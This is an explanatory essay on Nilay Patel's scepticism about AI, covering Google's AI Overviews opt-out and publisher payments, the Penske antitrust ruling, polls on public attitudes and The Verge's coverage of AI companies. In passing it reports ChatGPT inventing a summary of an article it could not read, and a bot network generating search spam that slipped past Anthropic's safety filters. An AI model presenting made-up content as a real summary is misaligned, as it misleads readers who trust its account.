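For a long time, publishers could refuse grounding only by giving up visibility in ordinary search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026). A setting called Google-Extended let them keep pages out of training for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, but not out of the summaries in AI Overviews.

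On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features in search without leaving search itself. Google began testing a switch for this with some British sites the same day. Using the switch doesn't affect a site's ranking in ordinary results, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Site owners in the US have since reported seeing it, according to *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*, a blog post by the marketing agency Herdl.

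The switch doesn't stop Google from training on a site's work. Blocking that still requires Google-Extended. The switch also applies only to whole sites, though controls for single pages are due in March 2027, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. A site that leaves also loses its links in the summaries. That may be a small loss, since few of the clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment came from such links. But Google can still write a summary from other sites and place it above the publisher's link. If The Verge withheld its headphone reviews, our traveller would probably get a competitor's recommendations. Leaving would bring back many readers only if most rivals left as well.

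In Britain, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search. Patel had asked Pichai for something close to that in 2024, but Pichai did not promise it.

### Will Google pay?

Google has started to pay some publishers through two programmes. The larger one had 400 publications by October 2026, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). It tests features for Google News, such as AI-written overviews of articles and audio briefings. According to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026), Google pays participants for the delivery and use of their content to develop new AI features. The 400 publications therefore aren't necessarily paid whenever an AI Overview uses their work.

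The "AI contribution pilot" comes closer to that. Google pays publishers when it judges that their content contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini, according to Davies and Guaglione's *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (2026). Around 100 publishers were taking part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One earned more than $1 million over a year and another about $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). Participants see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it, so they can't check whether it is fair. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked like a legal fig leaf.

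Penske, The Verge's new owner, tried to get better terms from Google by suing it under antitrust law in 2025. It argued that Google used its dominance in search to make publishers supply content for AI answers. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, dismissed the case on September 30, 2026, along with a similar one from the education company Chegg. Penske had described an agreement in which publishers provide content and get traffic in return. Mehta found that it had shown only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

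Publishers relied on Google to send them readers in exchange for their pages, but by Mehta's reasoning Google never agreed to keep doing so. This makes it harder to describe Google Zero as a broken bargain.

Mehta had already rejected another publisher's claims in March, including one of "tying", in which a seller makes customers take one product to get another. According to Press Gazette, he held that publishers were supplying content to Google, not buying a second product from it, and that Search and AI Overviews weren't separate products anyway. In the September ruling he expressed some sympathy for publishers whose work Google reuses without payment, but said antitrust law could not substitute for legislation. Penske can appeal, and the dismissal doesn't decide whether Google's summaries infringe copyright.

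## Why does Patel doubt the AI industry's promises, and does The Verge's coverage share his doubts?

Patel doubts that most people want what AI companies are selling, and he gave his reasons in an essay on April 23, 2026, *The people do not yearn for automation*. Technology executives know that AI is unpopular, he says, but they think the problem is marketing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said he would love better marketing, and his company had just spent $200 million, by Patel's figure, on a podcast that it hoped would make people like AI more. "You can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences," Patel replies, pointing out that they already use these products every day.

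### The argument about software brain

Many companies fit the software-brain view of the world as a set of databases. Zillow is a database of houses, Uber is a database of cars and riders, and The Verge's website is a database of stories. People who run such companies can change a lot by changing the data, and Patel thinks they easily come to believe everything else works the same way.

Patel accepts that AI has real value in business, because much office work consists of repeatedly collecting data, analysing it and acting on the result. A company also owns its data and can order its departments to make their systems work together. He says companies hire big consulting firms to produce slides justifying layoffs, a job AI can now do. He also concedes that AI is great for people who like building software, and that it will probably change everyone's relationship with computers.

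His first example of the limits is DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government. DOGE began by taking control of databases, and Patel says it failed because the databases didn't match reality. He says anyone who has run a database knows this problem and usually corrects the database, but he thinks the AI industry wants people to change instead.

His second example is law, which he knows better because he used to be a lawyer. Law and code both use formal language to control complicated systems, so engineers tend to assume that the right facts and the right rule will produce a predictable judgment. Patel says the legal system needs ambiguity, and that a lawyer can always argue the other side. The same view led him to call fair use a coin toss. He also applies it to an argument from Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court who came on Decoder to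 promote AI arbitration. She argued that people find the existing system unfair and would accept a worse result from an automated one if they felt heard.

Patel calls this "pure software brain", but admits he doesn't know whether McCormack is right. The label seems unfair, because her claim is about how people feel when they get a hearing, and she might be right even if law is nothing like code. She could test the claim by surveying people who had used her system.

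Patel thinks most of life outside work doesn't fit the software view. He has automated the lights, shades and heating in his house, but Apple, Google and Amazon have spent over a decade failing to interest most people in doing the same. A typical person has email in Gmail, messages in iMessage and workouts in Peloton, and sees no reason to connect them. An AI assistant becomes more useful as it gets access to more of this data, so the industry is asking people to make themselves "legible" to software, as Patel puts it, borrowing the columnist Ezra Klein's word. He expects most people to refuse, because they don't want constant surveillance that makes technology companies even more powerful.

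He had already seen some of this reaction when a Decoder episode on AI shopping agents reached YouTube viewers outside the show's usual audience. In a listener mailbag episode, The Verge's *All chaos and panic* (2025), he said these viewers were horrified to hear business people talk about "owning the customer". In July 2026 he made a similar objection to augmented reality glasses, in remarks that Willison quoted. The glasses need a camera that records everything the wearer sees and sends it to a cloud service, and Patel suggested that perhaps nobody should make them.

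### Do people dislike AI because they have used it?

Patel relies on three polls to show that the public has turned against AI.

| Pollster | What Patel cites |
|---|---|
| NBC News | AI is less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and slightly more popular than the war in Iran. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT or Copilot in the past month |
| Quinnipiac | Over half of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. More than 80% are concerned about it and 35% are excited |
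| Gallup (Gen Z only) | 18% are hopeful, down from 27% a year earlier. 31% are angry, up from 22% |

These figures show widespread worry, but Patel's statement that "a lot of people hate AI" goes a little beyond them. Fewer than a third of Gallup's young respondents said they were angry. Quinnipiac's percentages for concern and excitement add up to more than 115, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 15 percent of respondents were both concerned and excited.

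Patel also says that Gen Z uses AI the most and feels the most negative about it, which he takes as a sign that using AI makes people dislike it. But this is a comparison between generations, so the heaviest users within Gen Z could still be the most hopeful. Young people also have other reasons to be angry, such as looking for a first job while executives predict that AI will do those jobs. A survey that followed the same people as they started using AI would be better evidence.

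People who never use AI can't account for all the pessimism, though. Even if a third of Americans don't use chatbots and all of them expect more harm than good, at least a quarter of users would have to agree with them to make a majority. Patel is right that many users are pessimistic, even if their own use isn't the reason.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, removing AI Overviews left people just as satisfied with their searches. If the summaries made people angry, removing them should have raised satisfaction, so most people are probably indifferent to them, although AI Mode met more resistance.

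ChatGPT's popularity is an obvious objection to the essay. By Patel's own figure, it had 900 million weekly users and was approaching a billion. That total is worldwide, while the polls are American, so they don't necessarily conflict. People also keep using services they dislike, as Patel said of DoorDash in the mailbag episode, and some have no choice. One commenter on *Who Asked For This?*, a post by the writer Cal Newport, quoted his employer's new policy: "AI is not optional." But most weekly users presumably return because ChatGPT helps them with something.

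Someone who asks ChatGPT why a tomato plant has yellow leaves hasn't automated anything or connected an email account, so the user numbers don't show that people yearn for automation. They are also evidence against Patel's claim that AI requires people to turn their lives into a database. That claim is much truer of agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, than of chatbots.

People do want plenty of chores automated. Elizabeth Lopatto made this point in The Verge three days before Patel's essay, in a piece reposted as Digitpatrox's *Silicon Valley has forgotten what normal people want*. She shares many of his doubts, but writes that she already has several robot servants: a dishwasher, a washing machine and a dryer. They save her a great deal of labour without needing any information about her. Patel would have a stronger argument if he said that people welcome automation when it removes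 a chore and resist it when it adds one. That would explain resistance to the smart home, because using a light switch was never much work and setting up an automated one often is. But a good enough AI system might do the setup, and Patel doesn't explain why he says AI won't fix the smart home's problem.

Another commenter on Newport's post objected that nobody was asking for a thousand songs in their pocket before the iPod existed. The iPod shows that demand can appear after a product does, but not that it will, since the makers of failed products could have made the same argument.

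The blogger John Gruber, who called Patel's essay terrific, argues that the public doesn't always turn against new technology. He remembers people being optimistic and curious about the web and the smartphone. Others explain the hostility differently from Patel. The analyst Sara Watson told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that people object because they didn't ask for or consent to the AI that companies add to software and devices they already use. Newport blames the constant, frightening talk about AI, which ordinary users can't avoid.

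If Newport is right, some of the dislike comes from what executives say. Patel partly agrees, since he thinks their predictions about jobs make people feel helpless. But he overstates one of those predictions. He introduces a clip of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a forecast that AI will "wipe out all the jobs", and insists that this is no exaggeration. Amodei's warning in the clip is alarming but much narrower. He talks about entry-level office jobs in fields such as finance and consulting, and says there may be a serious employment crisis. If such warnings put people off, the industry also has a communication problem, though executives who believe the warnings can't honestly stop giving them.

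The industry's allies still hoped better persuasion would work. *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns sent AI companies an urgent memo in August 2026. The committee warned that the companies were losing the argument over data centres in Ohio and needed a way to win support for them.

By November, Patel was making his case differently. On The Vergecast, in remarks Willison quoted, he said AI products weren't good enough to justify drawbacks such as the whine of a data centre near someone's home. He said the industry would stay in trouble until people could see, without an advertising campaign, that its products made their lives better. In April he had said he couldn't imagine any reward that would make it worthwhile for people to turn themselves into a database. The November argument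 is more convincing because it allows that better products could change people's minds. But he weakened it by saying agents "aren't real", because in April he had described people paying thousands of dollars a month to run swarms of them.

### Can anyone check what AI produces?

In September 2026 Patel gave another reason for making the essay when he did. He thought people excited about AI were ignoring "the lack of verifiability in every domain except software", according to the excerpt Roush published. Verifiability means being able to check reliably whether an AI system's output is right. Programmers, for example, can run code and see whether it passes their tests.

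Such tests also help companies train models. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts that work, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable test for a marketing plan. If Patel is right, rapid progress in coding is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at other work.

Patel had encountered the problem himself in May 2024, when he asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his own articles. The Verge blocked ChatGPT from reading its pages, and the chatbot made up a summary, as Willison recorded at the time. Patel could tell because he had written the article, but most readers would have had to open it to find out, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

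Patel added that the line around software was "getting a little blurry now". Mathematics is the best example, because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to confirm that each step follows from the rules. When an AI system writes the proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but they don't have to trust the system's reasoning. So Patel's "every domain except software" was too broad, although a formal proof is itself a kind of code.

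His argument applies better to work without a single right answer, such as a research report. No program can establish that a report focuses on the most important findings. An expert can read the report and judge, but this takes the expert's time, which is a smaller problem than the one Patel described.

Law falls somewhere between. In late 2025 The Verge summed up a Decoder interview by saying that the head of LexisNexis, a legal research company, "promises his AI won't get you in trouble with a judge". A program can check that a cited case exists, which would prevent the most embarrassing mistakes, but not that a judge will find the argument persuasive.

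### How does The Verge cover AI companies?

In The Verge's December 2025 mailbag episode, Patel said that ignoring AI won't make it go away and that he wanted to offer "a little bit of critical distance from the hype". He had all but ignored crypto because he found it boring and useless, but he expected AI to produce a new class of applications. He also said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could not reach AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He promised listeners that he would say so "over and over again". That is a strange promise for an editor to make, because the scientific question is still open and new evidence could prove him wrong.

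A few pieces by and about Patel's colleagues give some idea of whether they share his doubts, but they can't show the overall balance of The Verge's coverage. They are prominent features and interviews, not routine news or product reviews, where the site would be most likely to praise an AI tool. A proper test would choose AI stories at random, hide the bylines and have several people rate them alongside stories about another subject, such as phones.

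*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) has the most detailed reporting among them. It profiles Anthropic's societal impacts team, which had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. The team's leader, Deep Ganguli, promised to publish "inconvenient truths" about AI. In an example Field gives, the team found a network of bots trying to produce spam for search engines, which Anthropic's own safety filters had missed, and published the finding. Clio, a tool that groups conversations with Claude by topic so the team can see how people use it, helped find the network.

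Field also disclosed that Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with her throughout the visit and wouldn't let her look at the team's desks, or even at a photograph of them. The team's work needs the company's approval, and she asked how long the team's freedom would last with so much money at stake and a hostile Trump administration. Ganguli said leadership had always supported him, and Field reported no case of Anthropic suppressing research. Her reporting was sceptical, but she gave the team credit and let its members answer her doubts.

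Patel presented the story more dramatically. When Field came on Decoder that week, he introduced the team as people who study how AI might "ruin the world", and the episode's title was *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*. Field had given good reasons to expect pressure, but the team members told her they hadn't felt any from their bosses. They complained more about a lack of time and staff.

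Patel interviewed IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, for *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, which The Verge published on December 1, 2025. Krishna promised that AI would get much cheaper and said that the boom was not a bubble. He argued that better chips, new chip designs and better software could each cut costs tenfold, and that even a fraction of the combined saving would make AI about 30 times cheaper in five years. Patel said in his introduction that he was pretty sure the bubble would pop. He pointed out that the fibre-optic cable left from the dotcom crash is still useful, while AI chips wear out. Krishna answered that the buildings, power plants and networks would outlast the chips.

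Patel pressed IBM's Krishna hard on money, but the two agreed on a good deal. Krishna put the cost of the data centres that companies had announced at about $8 trillion and did not expect them to earn enough to pay for it, according to Williams in *IBM’s Krishna*. He also gave today's language models at most a 1 percent chance of leading to AGI. The headline was favourable to IBM. The company says that an AI coding assistant made a team of 6,000 about 45 percent more productive and that it is hiring more engineers as a result. Patel was far rougher with Superhuman's chief executive in March 2026, but Superhuman had used Patel's name, along with other people's.

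Lopatto's essay is harsher than anything Patel said to Krishna. She ridicules Altman's remark that he needed ChatGPT to tell him how to raise a baby, and Musk's promise of humanoid robot servants. In her view, Silicon Valley used to find out what customers needed and now expects them to go along with whatever future it invents. She groups large language models with fads such as NFTs (tradable digital tokens) and the metaverse, though she admits the models are more useful. She also claims that only the US government could be a big enough customer to justify their cost. Patel, by contrast, thinks AI has found a real market in business. He said his essay had been on his mind for weeks, so the two may have influenced each other, but they disagree about how much AI is worth.

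AI drew more feedback than any other subject on Decoder in 2025, one of the show's producers said in the mailbag episode, and some listeners wanted the show to "burn it to the ground". They also complained that Alex Heath and Casey Newton, who filled in while Patel was on parental leave, weren't critical enough of the industry. Those listeners found the show softer on AI companies when Patel was away.
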